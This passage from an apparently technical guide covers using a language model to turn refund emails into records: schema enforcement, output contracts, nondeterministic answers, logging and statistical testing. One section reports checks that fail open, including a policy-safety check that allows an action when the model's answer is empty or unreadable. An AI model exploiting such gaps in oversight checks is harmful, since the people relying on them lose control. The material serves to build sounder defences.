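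The guarantee covers only form, and it can make the content worse. Suppose a customer writes that the kettle from order 48213 arrived cracked and asks for a refund, but mentions no amount. The schema requires a number. The model's probabilities for the start of the amount might look like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed by the schema | Probability after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
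| null (no value) | 0.90 | No | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.03 | Yes | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.20 |

The model assigned a 90% probability to giving no amount, but the record will contain one anyway, perhaps 35.00. Nothing in the record distinguishes it from an amount the customer actually wrote.

The remedy is to let the model return "unknown" as an answer. The schema can allow null as an amount and include UNCLEAR among the reason codes. UNCLEAR should be separate from OTHER, which means the customer gave a reason that isn't on the list. The contract also needs a limit on how often the reader may return these answers, because a reader that returned UNCLEAR for every email would never give a wrong reason.

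### Valid records with wrong values

The benefits of constrained decoding are clearest in small models. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five of them on 14 tasks. Four of the models produced valid output on 79% to 93% of the tasks without constrained decoding and on all of them with it. The fifth reached 100% either way. Two models that had written prices as text, such as "$4.98", now wrote them as numbers, with the correct values. But some valid output was still wrong. When a task required searching the web and then sending an email, one model left out the email, which the schema allowed, and another wrote only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the message.

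The closest test to the refund reader's task is *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026), in which models extracted fields from 995 workplace emails, such as support tickets and sick-leave requests. Every model received the schema and an example in its prompt. When the researchers also enforced the schema, outright failures across all models fell from 1,597 to 18. But the number of completely correct records also fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646, and smaller mistakes, mostly wrong values, rose from 14,171 to 20,652.

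For the shop, that could be a bad trade. Staff notice an unreadable record, but a readable one with a wrong value is a silent failure, meaning it looks normal and raises no error. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because it used older models and emails written by GPT-4o, and counted small differences in wording as mistakes.

Newer models also follow a schema more reliably than they fill in the right values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.3% of the time but got every field right in only 46.9% of its records. The scoring was strict here too, with "United States" marked wrong if the expected answer was "American", and the researchers turned reasoning off where they could. The shop therefore shouldn't expect half its records to be wrong, but a 99% pass rate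 on the schema doesn't show that the values are right.

### Whether a format lowers accuracy

A required format might also make a model worse at the task. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that strict formats hurt reasoning but could help with classification, where they limit the model to the permitted answers. Later experiments suggest that the effect depends heavily on the model.

Lee and colleagues tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered the average scores of six openly published models by between 0.9 and 6.6 percentage points. Three recent commercial models gained 1 to 3 points. Constrained decoding lowered the open models' scores further, but by less than the request did.

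*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found much larger losses on harder problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% on difficult mathematics when it had to answer in JSON, although Lee and colleagues had seen it improve by about a point on a broader set. Fan's format was unusually demanding, with fields for the approach and for each step and its verification, and Haiku often ran out of tokens before finishing. The same format did not affect Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a difference of only seven problems out of 133.

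Very small models can also do badly on simple tasks. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that turned meeting requests into calendar entries. When the format was described only in the prompt, 91.5% of the entries were right. When the software enforced the schema, only 48.0% were right, although every entry was valid in both cases. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one, and nearly all the other errors were also wrong durations.

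Fan recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model work out its answer in ordinary text before putting it into the format, and so did Lee and colleagues. The refund reader probably doesn't need this step if it uses a recent commercial model, because finding an amount in an email takes little reasoning. The shop can check by running its 500 test emails with and without the enforced schema, which would cost about $2 at the price assumed earlier.

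### What existing programs check

Programmers check the outputs of models, but often not for the right things. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent programs call a model. AI agents wrote the contract each call needed, working from a description of the call's job without seeing the code. The researchers compared each contract with what the code enforced, and reviewed the AI agents' work by hand. In 82% of cases, code checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met the whole contract, and the median call met a third of it.

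What counts as necessary is partly a matter of opinion. Weng and colleagues concluded that 83% of the gaps could not be exploited, often because another check caught the problem. Among the rest, they identified 60 ways a bad answer could do damage and reproduced 38 of them in tests. A change to the code blocked the original attack in all 38 cases.

Many of the gaps came from code that checked the form of a model's answer but not its meaning. STORM, a program that researches and writes articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or "No." The code rejects the topic only if the answer starts with "No", so a refusal to answer or a lowercase "no" counts as approval. An optional safety check in Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, asks a model whether an action complies with a policy and allows the action if the answer is empty or unreadable.

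Weng and colleagues also distinguish three ways to enforce a clause. Developers can put it in the prompt, check the result in code, or withhold the access needed to violate it. They found 268 rules about form that appeared only in a prompt, although code could have checked them. Meyer could let programmers switch off the checks on a function they trusted, but a model call needs its checks on every email for as long as it is in use.

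### A sample contract

This contract is between the owner of the refund reader and the systems that use its records. The model's provider hasn't agreed to it, so the owner is responsible for the model's mistakes. The numbers in it are examples.

| Subject | Clause | How the shop enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The payments system, the fraud score and the monthly report use the records. Anyone else asks the owner first. | The owner keeps the list |
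| Assumptions | Each email concerns one order, and the sender is the customer who placed it. | Staff review 50 emails a month |
| Input | The caller supplies the text of one email, up to 20,000 characters. | Code sends anything else to staff |
| Form | Each record has an order number, an amount, a currency and a reason. The first three may be null. The reason is a listed code, OTHER or UNCLEAR. | Constrained decoding, then a check in code |
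| Facts | The order exists and belongs to the sender. The currency matches the order. The amount is above zero and no more than the customer paid, minus earlier refunds. | Code checks the order database |
| Missing information | The reader returns null or UNCLEAR if the email doesn't contain the answer. | The prompt asks for this; code sends these records to staff |
| Error rates | For English-language refund emails from the last three months, at most 1% of the records that pass all checks have a wrong field, and at most 0.2% have a wrong amount. The reader returns null or UNCLEAR for at most 1% of emails that do contain the answer. | Staff check a random sample every quarter |
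| Judgement | The head of customer service decides disputed reason codes. | Staff add each decision to their written guidelines |
| Access | The reader can't send money or change an order. | It has no access to either system |
| Failures | If the model refuses, doesn't finish or fails a check, the email goes to staff. The reader never fills in a default value. | Code |
| Users' duties | Every user can correct a wrong record after receiving it. | The owner tests this with each user once a year |
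| Not promised | That any single record is right, that the same email always gets the same answer, or that the mix of reason codes stays the same. | Users confirm that they have read this |
| Changes | The owner measures the error rates again before changing the prompt, the settings or the model version, and tells all users. | A release needs the new results |

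## Why the same request can return different answers

The refund reader's contract doesn't guarantee the same record for the same email. If a customer whose parcel arrived late and crushed sends the same complaint twice, the model may return DAMAGED for the first copy and LATE for the second, even though the shop changed nothing in between.

The same request can return different answers because the serving software is designed to pick tokens at random, or because the machines round their calculations differently from one run to the next. The provider may also have changed the model or the way it runs, which a later section covers.

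### Sampling and temperature

A model's probabilities for the next token start out as scores, and the temperature setting, T, controls how the software converts them. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the best-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Two related settings, top_k and top_p, exclude unlikely tokens before the draw.

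*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) applies the formula to a support agent choosing its first step after a refund request. The example uses invented scores and treats each action as a single token.

| Action | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Pass the case to staff | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask the customer a question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
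| Refuse the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

If 10,000 customers sent this agent the same message, it would refuse about 190 of them at temperature 1 and nearly 800 at temperature 2.

The random numbers come from an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. Sampling is therefore repeatable if the caller can fix the seed and everything else stays the same. More often, programmers who want repeatable answers set the temperature to zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so the software skips it and picks the token with the highest score.

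### Rounding and other customers' traffic

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but answers can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

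The variation starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4:

((100 + 0.4) + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

(100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

In the first line, each 0.4 disappears when the computer rounds 100.4 down to 100. In the second, the computer adds two of the 0.4s first, and their sum of 0.8 is large enough to change the result. Real hardware rounds in binary and usually keeps more digits while adding, so the differences are usually much smaller.

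The order of addition depends on how busy the server is, because the server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. Each processor core can work on complete sums when the batch is large, but some cores would be idle when it is small, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add the partial results. The shop's email can therefore produce slightly different scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

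According to an analysis by Thinking Machines, a server gives the same answers when it receives exactly the same set of requests, but an answer can change when the other requests in its batch change. A caller controls only its own request and can't see the others. The variation is often attributed to parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the result never changed.

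Tiny differences in the scores matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. For the parcel that arrived late and crushed, DAMAGED might score 5.001 and LATE 5.000. A change of 0.002 can reverse their order. At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the reason code would then change from DAMAGED to LATE.

Each token then becomes part of the input for the next one. All 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts split further after that. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *LLM-42* when they ran requests alone and then in changing batches. Hundreds of tokens usually matched, but after the first difference most pairs of texts diverged again almost immediately.

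Both birthplaces are correct, so the 80 different texts don't necessarily contradict each other. A refund record is also short, so rounding has fewer chances to change it. Being short helps less if the model first reasons at length, because a change in the reasoning can affect the record. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, callers can't switch off reasoning in Claude Opus 5.5, though they can influence how much it does.

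Thinking Machines then replaced the routines that did the additions with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts came out identical, which is strong evidence for their explanation, at least for the model and software they tested. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Atıl and colleagues in which the output of every hosted model tested also varied, under settings that should have made it repeatable.

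### Cached prompts

The refund reader sends the same instructions with all 10,000 emails. A server can avoid reprocessing them each time by caching its intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reusing them when another request begins the same way. OpenAI's *Changelog* announced an option in October 2026 to keep such results for 12 hours. Caching saves money and time, and callers tend to assume it doesn't affect the answers.

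*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this assumption on small open models. The researchers ran 80 tasks in which an agent used tools over about ten requests. They set the temperature to zero and sent one request at a time, so no other traffic could affect the batch. With caching off, they ran the tasks twice in each of ten configurations, which combined different models, number formats and serving programs. Every token and every reported probability was identical in both runs.

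With caching on, the results depended on whether the server reused its earlier work or recomputed it. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, the agent's output differed in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with weights compressed to about four bits, as people often do to fit a model on cheaper hardware. These are averages over ten random orderings of the tasks. Any difference in wording counted, even if the agent did the same thing.

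Compression mainly made the changes in the scores larger, without making near-ties much more common. This happened because the serving program used different arithmetic for compressed weights. When the researchers converted the four-bit weights back to a 16-bit format, the share of tasks that differed fell to 33.4%.

The gap between the two leading scores largely determined whether a token could change. In the four-bit model, 19 of the 42 tokens with a gap below 0.1 changed, but none of the 8,038 with a gap above 3 did. So rounding should not change the refund reader's answer to an email that plainly describes a cracked kettle. It is mostly a risk for ambiguous emails, which staff may also disagree about.

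Long chains of requests are more exposed than single ones. In a separate test with mathematics problems, caching changed only 3.5% of the 16-bit model's answers. If each of ten requests independently had a 3.5% chance of changing, the chance that at least one changed would be

1 − 0.965¹⁰ ≈ 30%

which is not far from the 37.4% for the agent, although the tasks were different.

Caching had no detectable effect on overall accuracy in the mathematics test. Across 1,300 comparisons, 13 answers were right only with caching and 7 only without it, a net gain of 0.46 percentage points. The uncertainty interval runs from a loss of 0.15 points to a gain of 1.15. The test provides little evidence about agents' accuracy. The researchers used it because their models solved too few of the agent tasks to show a difference.

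An unchanged average is little help to somebody investigating one refund. Suppose a customer complains that the shop recorded a crushed parcel as LATE. A programmer runs the email again and gets DAMAGED, which suggests that the original error never happened. Or the programmer adds a sentence to the prompt, gets DAMAGED, and credits the new sentence, although the old prompt might have given the same answer that afternoon. (The next section deals with repeated test runs.)

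An auditor has a similar problem, because rerunning the request shows what the model returns now, which may not be what it returned when the shop made its decision.

The study used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card, so its percentages may not apply to large hosted models. The researchers could repeat the cached results on their test machine by restoring the cache to the same state. Customers of a hosted service usually can't do that, because the state may depend on earlier requests they no longer control.

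### The price of deterministic serving

Engineers can make a server return the same answer to the same request every time, but the server then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines' test job of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved routine cut the time to 42 seconds.

Gond and colleagues measured the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program, on large batches. Throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, fell by between 24% and 36%. The mode also slowed requests that didn't need it. A batch of eleven ordinary requests ran at 931 tokens per second, but when one of the eleven required a repeatable answer, throughput for the whole batch fell to about 415.

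LLM-42 generates tokens in the ordinary way, then checks them in fixed-size groups so that the additions in the check always follow the same order. At the first token that doesn't match, the system substitutes the check's token, discards everything after it, and continues from there. Only requests that need repeatable answers go through the check. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

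Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant routines caused a larger slowdown in another serving program, vLLM, reducing throughput by up to 74%. Their system, CoRun, keeps the faster routines but always generates tokens in batches of the same size, filling empty places with dummy tokens. It processes each new prompt alone. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than the batch-invariant version's. The dummy tokens waste computation when there are few real requests, so the method suits large jobs better than a service with occasional traffic.

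The repeatability test used only 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer, whereas the Feynman texts first diverged at the 103rd token. But the test also compared probabilities, which matched exactly, so it could have detected rounding differences before they changed a token. The guarantee does not cover changes in hardware, routine versions or number formats. A server upgrade can therefore change the answers even in a deterministic system.

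The cost might be acceptable for the refund reader. If a provider charged in proportion to machine time, a 24% to 36% loss of throughput would raise the shop's assumed annual fee from $7,300 to between $9,600 and $11,400, and a 74% loss would raise it to about $28,000. The shop can't install any of these systems on a provider's servers, so it would have to run an open model on machines it controls or find a provider that offers deterministic serving.

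### The end of temperature zero

Some callers can no longer turn off random sampling. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its API dated October 21, 2026 returns an error if a request includes temperature, top_p or top_k. Earlier versions already reject non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later models. Anthropic has released client libraries that use the October version by default, so a routine library update can break code that sets a temperature. These errors are easier to notice than a setting that OpenRouter silently ignores.

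OpenAI has made similar changes. Its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't accept custom values for temperature or top_p. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message for an earlier model that reads "Only the default (1) value is supported." Settings can differ even between models from the same company, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*. A team using any company's model should check the documentation for the exact model it calls.

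For these models, random sampling is probably a bigger source of variation than rounding. With two possible answers whose scores differ by g, the chance of drawing the lower-scoring one at temperature 1 is

1 / (1 + exp(g))

A gap of 3 was enough to prevent every change in the caching experiment, but here the lower-scoring answer would still come up about 5% of the time. At a gap of 7, it would come up about once in 1,100 draws.

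Anthropic recommends guiding the model with the prompt instead. This can make the random draw matter less, though it doesn't turn it off. If the shop tells the model to use DAMAGED for any parcel that is both late and crushed, the gap between the two codes' probabilities should grow. The shop may be unable to measure that gap directly, since GPT-6 Astra doesn't report token probabilities either.

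### Repeatable, correct and stable answers

An answer is repeatable if the same request always produces it, and stable if harmless changes to the request, such as an extra comma, don't alter it. Neither property makes an answer correct. The old parser, for example, missed the kettle described as "in two pieces" every time.

Deterministic serving also does not remove near-ties. If DAMAGED leads LATE by 0.001, a deterministic server will always return DAMAGED for that exact email, but it may always return LATE for another customer who describes the same damage in slightly different words. The shop would help both customers more by deciding which code applies and putting the rule in the prompt.

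Ordinary code can provide the repeatability that the payments system needs. The shop can save the first accepted record under the email's ID and return it for every later request about that email. Then, if a network failure makes the payments system repeat its request, a 35-euro refund can't become a 53-euro one. A second copy of the email would have a new ID, so the shop still needs its check for earlier refunds on the same order.

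### What to log

The shop needs a record of each decision to explain it later, because repeating the request may return a different answer. The same model may also no longer be available. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own API on November 30, 2026, and requests to it now fail.

Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging every step that led to an action, including the full input to the model and the results of any checks. For each email, the refund reader could save the following:

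| What to save | Why the shop may need it |
|---|---|
| The complete request: instructions, email, schema and settings, including any left at their defaults | The prompt in use today may differ from the one in use that day |
| The model name requested, the name in the response, the API version and the library version | An alias or a default may have pointed to something else |
| The time and the provider's request ID | The provider can look for a fault on its side |
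| The raw response, including any refusal or sign that it was unfinished | A bug in the shop's own code may have changed a correct answer |
| The number of input tokens that came from a cache | Caching may explain why a new run gives a different answer |
| The order data used in the checks, and the result of each check | The order may have changed since then |
| Every retry, the final record, and what the payments system or staff did with it | The first answer may not be the one that moved the money |

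An organization that runs its own model should also record the serving software and its version, the number format of the weights, the hardware, the cache settings and the seed.

Providers supply some of this information. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer diagnostics that help explain why a request did or didn't reuse cached work. In October 2026, Anthropic also began testing a feature that sends traces of API requests to a customer's own monitoring system. The model's reasoning is harder to obtain. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic omits the reasoning text from the response unless the caller asks for a summary.

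Storing the log would be cheap, since at 10 kilobytes per email it would grow by about 37 gigabytes a year. But it would contain the names and complaints of everybody who asked for a refund, so the shop has to decide who may read it and when to delete it.

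## Testing a component whose output varies

Programmers usually check a component with unit tests, short programs that each run one case and compare the result with a known answer. If the old refund parser had 200 of them, a programmer could run them all after every edit, and a single failure would mean a bug.

Suppose the shop runs the same 200 cases on the model call. The model gets each case right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 pass is

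0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

At least one case fails in 87% of runs, even though nobody has changed anything. A real regression also barely changes this rate. If a prompt edit lowers one case's pass rate from 99% to 90%, the chance that every case passes falls only from 13% to 12%.

Developers often rerun unreliable tests when they fail. With up to three attempts, an email that the model gets right half the time passes 87.5% of the time, so rerunning hides the emails that need attention. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that PyTest and Unittest, two common Python testing tools, have no built-in support for varying outputs, and calls for tests that check the distribution of results over repeated runs.

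Ordinary tests still work for the code around the model call. A programmer can save some model responses, including a refusal, an unfinished record and an amount larger than the order, then run the checking code on them and require every test to pass. To test the model itself, the shop needs to estimate how often it reads emails correctly.

### Building the test set

The shop could test the refund reader like this:

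1. Draw emails at random from the last three months, the period named in the contract. Emails that programmers invent tend to be clearer than real ones.
2. Have two employees write down the right record for each email without seeing the model's answer. The head of customer service settles any disagreements.
3. Group the emails by risk, and add extra emails to the small but risky groups.
4. Run each email several times with the settings used in production.
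5. Decide what error rate is acceptable in each group before looking at the results.
6. Hold back most of the emails until a version is ready for release.

The grouping matters because an average can hide a high error rate in one group. In the earlier example, the model misread 0.8% of the easier emails and 3% of the harder ones, which made up a tenth of the total. A random sample of 500 would contain about 50 harder emails, and the standard error (the typical sampling error) of their error rate would be 2.4 percentage points. With 250 emails of each kind, it falls to 1.1 points. The shop can still calculate the overall rate by giving the easier group a weight of 90%, though the standard error of that estimate rises slightly, from 0.44 to 0.51 points.

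Grouping also helps when tests are slow, as with agents that work for an hour on each task. Asgari and Olsthoorn (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared 14 ways of picking a fifth of a benchmark's tasks to estimate an agent's success rate on all of them. Choosing tasks by category had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks.

Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If the shop tests 20 independent groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The shop can correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of groups, but it then needs more emails to detect a real problem.

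The held-back emails protect against a subtler error, which is overestimating a prompt's accuracy because it was chosen or edited using the test set. Suppose a programmer tries 20 prompts, all of which would get 97% of emails right in the long run. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 98.4% on a set of 500 emails by luck alone. Repeatedly adding sentences to the prompt to fix particular test emails also inflates the score. The held-back set gives an unbiased score the first time, but it becomes less reliable whenever somebody edits the prompt in response to the results, so the shop has to keep adding new emails. Neither set can include emails that appear as examples in the prompt.

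### How many emails are enough

If the reader has a failure rate of p, the chance that it makes no errors on n independent emails is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. No failures in 3,000 independent trials supports a failure rate below about 0.1%. For the refund reader, 0.1% would still mean ten wrong records a day. (A later section deals with failures too rare for this kind of test.)

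Under the contract, at most 0.2% of accepted records may have a wrong amount. To show this with 95% confidence, the shop would need a sample of 1,500 records with no wrong amounts. The contract also allows at most 1% of records to have any wrong field. A sample of 300 records with no errors would support that, but a good reader would usually make at least one error in 300 records and fail the test. For the 1% limit, the table shows how many errors the shop can allow at 95% confidence, and how often a reader with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass.

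| Records checked | Wrong records allowed | Chance that the reader passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% |
| 500 | 1 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 1,500 | 8 | 66% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% |

The 500 test emails used so far are therefore too few. If the model misreads five of them, the measured error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 2.3%. Checking 3,000 records every quarter, at a minute each and $25 an hour, would cost $5,000 a year, which is within the $7,200 assumed earlier for monitoring.

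Running the same emails again is cheaper than labelling new ones, but it adds less information. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of noise. For n emails with K runs each, the variance of the average score is

(V + W / K) / n

where V is the variance between emails, since some are harder than others, and W is the average variance between runs of the same email. More runs reduce only the second part.

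Suppose the model always misreads 0.5% of emails and misreads another 1.5% one time in three, for an overall error rate of 1%. One run of 500 emails estimates that rate with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, and five runs of the same emails reduce it to 0.38. One run of 2,500 different emails reduces it to 0.20 with the same number of calls as the five runs. The extra 2,000 labels would cost about $830 if each took a minute, compared with $4 for the calls. Repeated runs still help find emails for which the model's output varies, which often need a clearer rule in the prompt.

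Five clean runs of 600 emails therefore provide fewer than 3,000 independent trials. If the model always treats an email the same way, they provide only 600, and the rule of three gives 0.5% rather than 0.1%. Different emails can also be related, for example when hundreds of customers complain about the same faulty kettle. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions.

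*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats paraphrases of one question as related for the same reason. It also cites Messing's finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier test results. The test would then measure a different system from the one customers use, and it might not be more precise.

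### Comparing two versions

Suppose a new prompt lowers the share of correct records from 97% to 95%. The shop wants an 80% chance of noticing (statisticians call this the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If it tests each version on a separate sample, each sample needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.97 × 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.02² ≈ 1,500 emails

where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. A fall from 99% to 98%, which would double the number of wrong records, takes about 2,300 emails per version.

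Testing both versions on the same emails usually takes fewer emails than testing each on different ones, because it removes most of the luck in which emails each version gets. The number needed then depends on how many answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 3% get worse and 1% get better, the shop needs about 780 emails. If 2.5% get worse and 0.5% get better, it needs about 580. Using the same emails doesn't reduce the number needed if the two versions' errors are unrelated.

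Random variation limits the benefit of comparing two versions on the same emails, since two runs of the same version will also disagree on some of them. Repeated runs therefore help more when comparing two versions than when testing one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) concludes that comparing models on the same questions can reveal differences several times smaller, especially when the noise between runs is larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

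Published comparisons of models often ignore statistical uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for calculating it, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models on the leaderboard were not statistically significant.

### An early study of model updates

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) was among the first papers to examine how to regression-test a hosted model. A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. In ordinary software, one failed regression test is enough to show a bug.

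The study used five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, and treated each of the ten possible pairs as an update. The models labeled 1,000 comments from a public website and 174 GitHub discussions as toxic or non-toxic. The study tried four prompts: a short instruction before the text, the same instruction after it, a detailed explanation of toxicity, and a short instruction with two examples.

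Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of update, prompt and dataset, usually by more than 5%. The same update could raise accuracy with one prompt and lower it with another. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on the website comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the short instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with the two examples. Programs that used the alias "gpt-3.5-turbo" got this update without any change to their code.

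Overall, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. Even when average accuracy rose, at least one previously right answer became wrong in 88% of cases. On GitHub, 90% of the regressions involved toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the dataset.

Updates can change answers that a model had been giving consistently. Ma and colleagues ran each input 20 times at a temperature of 0.7, and the model gave the same answer all 20 times for 63.8% of the regressions. The shop therefore can't limit its tests to the emails on which its current model's answers vary.

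The study's numbers are dated, and accuracy was a poor measure for the website comments. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that labelled everything non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, higher than any combination of model and prompt in the study. Ma and colleagues report similar results with F1, which gives less credit for labelling everything non-toxic. Their main recommendation, to set thresholds for meaningful groups of inputs, still holds up well. Single answers change too often to serve as tests, and an overall average hides too much.

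### What developers test

Agent developers mostly test the parts that behave like ordinary software. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined tests from 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. Over 70% of the testing effort went into deterministic parts such as tools and workflows. Prompts appeared in about 1% of tests, and about 1% of the applications' tests used DeepEval, a tool in which a model scores the output. These last figures are rough because the researchers read only 382 of the 110,891 application tests, so 1% of their sample is about four tests.

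*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) found conventional tests in 87.3% of 157 open-source agent projects. About half had some way of evaluating the agent's behaviour, such as a benchmark. The study recorded whether test and evaluation files existed, but not whether they caught anything.

Companies may test more than their public code suggests, but people do much of that testing. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of the 31 teams that answered a question about evaluation used human checking, 52% used models as judges and 42% used fixed rules. Of 20 teams interviewed in depth, 15 had no set of test cases with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests.

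Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Untestable?*, read 99 reports by students who had built applications on language models. The students mostly tested their applications by hand, and fewer wrote automated tests.

### Tests that need no known answer

Labels take more work to produce than the rest of a test set, but metamorphic tests don't need them. Each test uses a rule for how the output should respond to a known change in the input. For example, if a programmer rewords an email without changing its meaning, the amount in the record should stay the same. If the two amounts differ, at least one is wrong, and the programmer doesn't need to know which to detect the error.

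For the refund reader, the rules could include:

- Adding "Have a nice weekend" to the end changes nothing in the record.
- Replacing order number 48213 with 48231 changes the order number and no other field.
- Replacing "35 euros" with "53 euros" changes only the amount.
- Removing the amount from the email makes the amount null.

The last rule tests for invented amounts, which a strict schema can cause. The shop could apply all four rules to thousands of unlabelled emails.

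Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such rules from earlier research. They used 36 of them in about 560,000 tests of three models on tasks such as answering questions and judging whether a text is positive. The models broke the rules in 18% of tests. The researchers checked more than 900 violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. False alarms most often came from changes that altered the input too little or too much, as when a misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul".

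The tests also missed roughly three quarters of the model's wrong answers. In about 27% of tests, the original answer was wrong but the rule still held, usually because the model made the same mistake on both versions. In only about 10%, the original answer was wrong and the rule was broken. In another 11%, the original answer was right but the rule was broken, which revealed faults that a labelled test of the original input would miss.

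The models in this study are old, and some of the tasks had several acceptable answers. Tests of the refund reader should raise fewer false alarms, because code can replace an order number exactly and compare two amounts without judging their meaning. The shop still has to allow for random variation. If an unchanged email gets a different reason code in 2% of repeated runs, and a reworded one does in 5%, the rewording accounts for only about three percentage points.

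### Models as judges

Code can compare two amounts, but it can't determine whether a reason code suits an email. Some teams use a second model, called a judge, for this check. It receives the email, the record and written criteria, and outputs "right" or "wrong".

To check a judge, staff label a sample of records themselves and compare their answers with the judge's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses two figures from this comparison: the judge's sensitivity t, the share of right records it accepts, and its specificity s, the share of wrong records it rejects. If the judge accepts a share a of all records, the share that is really right is

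(a + s − 1) / (t + s − 1)

Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 records are wrong, and the judge accepts 98% of the right records and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. It then rejects 198 right records and 80 wrong ones, so the raw error rate is 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate. The formula corrects it to 1%.

The correction is unreliable when errors are rare. If staff estimate the sensitivity from 500 correct records, they could easily be off by a percentage point. If the judge really accepts 97% of correct records and the shop assumes 98%, the corrected error rate comes out at 2.3%. So the shop can't use this judge to show that the reader meets its 1% limit unless staff label far more records, and with that many labels they could measure the error rate directly. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a method for testing whether a failure rate is below a limit that uses a large judged set and a small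 labelled one and accounts for the judge's errors.

The same judge would help find errors. Staff could read the 278 rejected records in under five hours and catch 80 of the day's 100 mistakes. They would also have to sample the accepted records, which contain the other 20. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, all the interviewed teams that used judges combined them with human review. Some sent low-confidence cases to experts and checked a random share of the rest.

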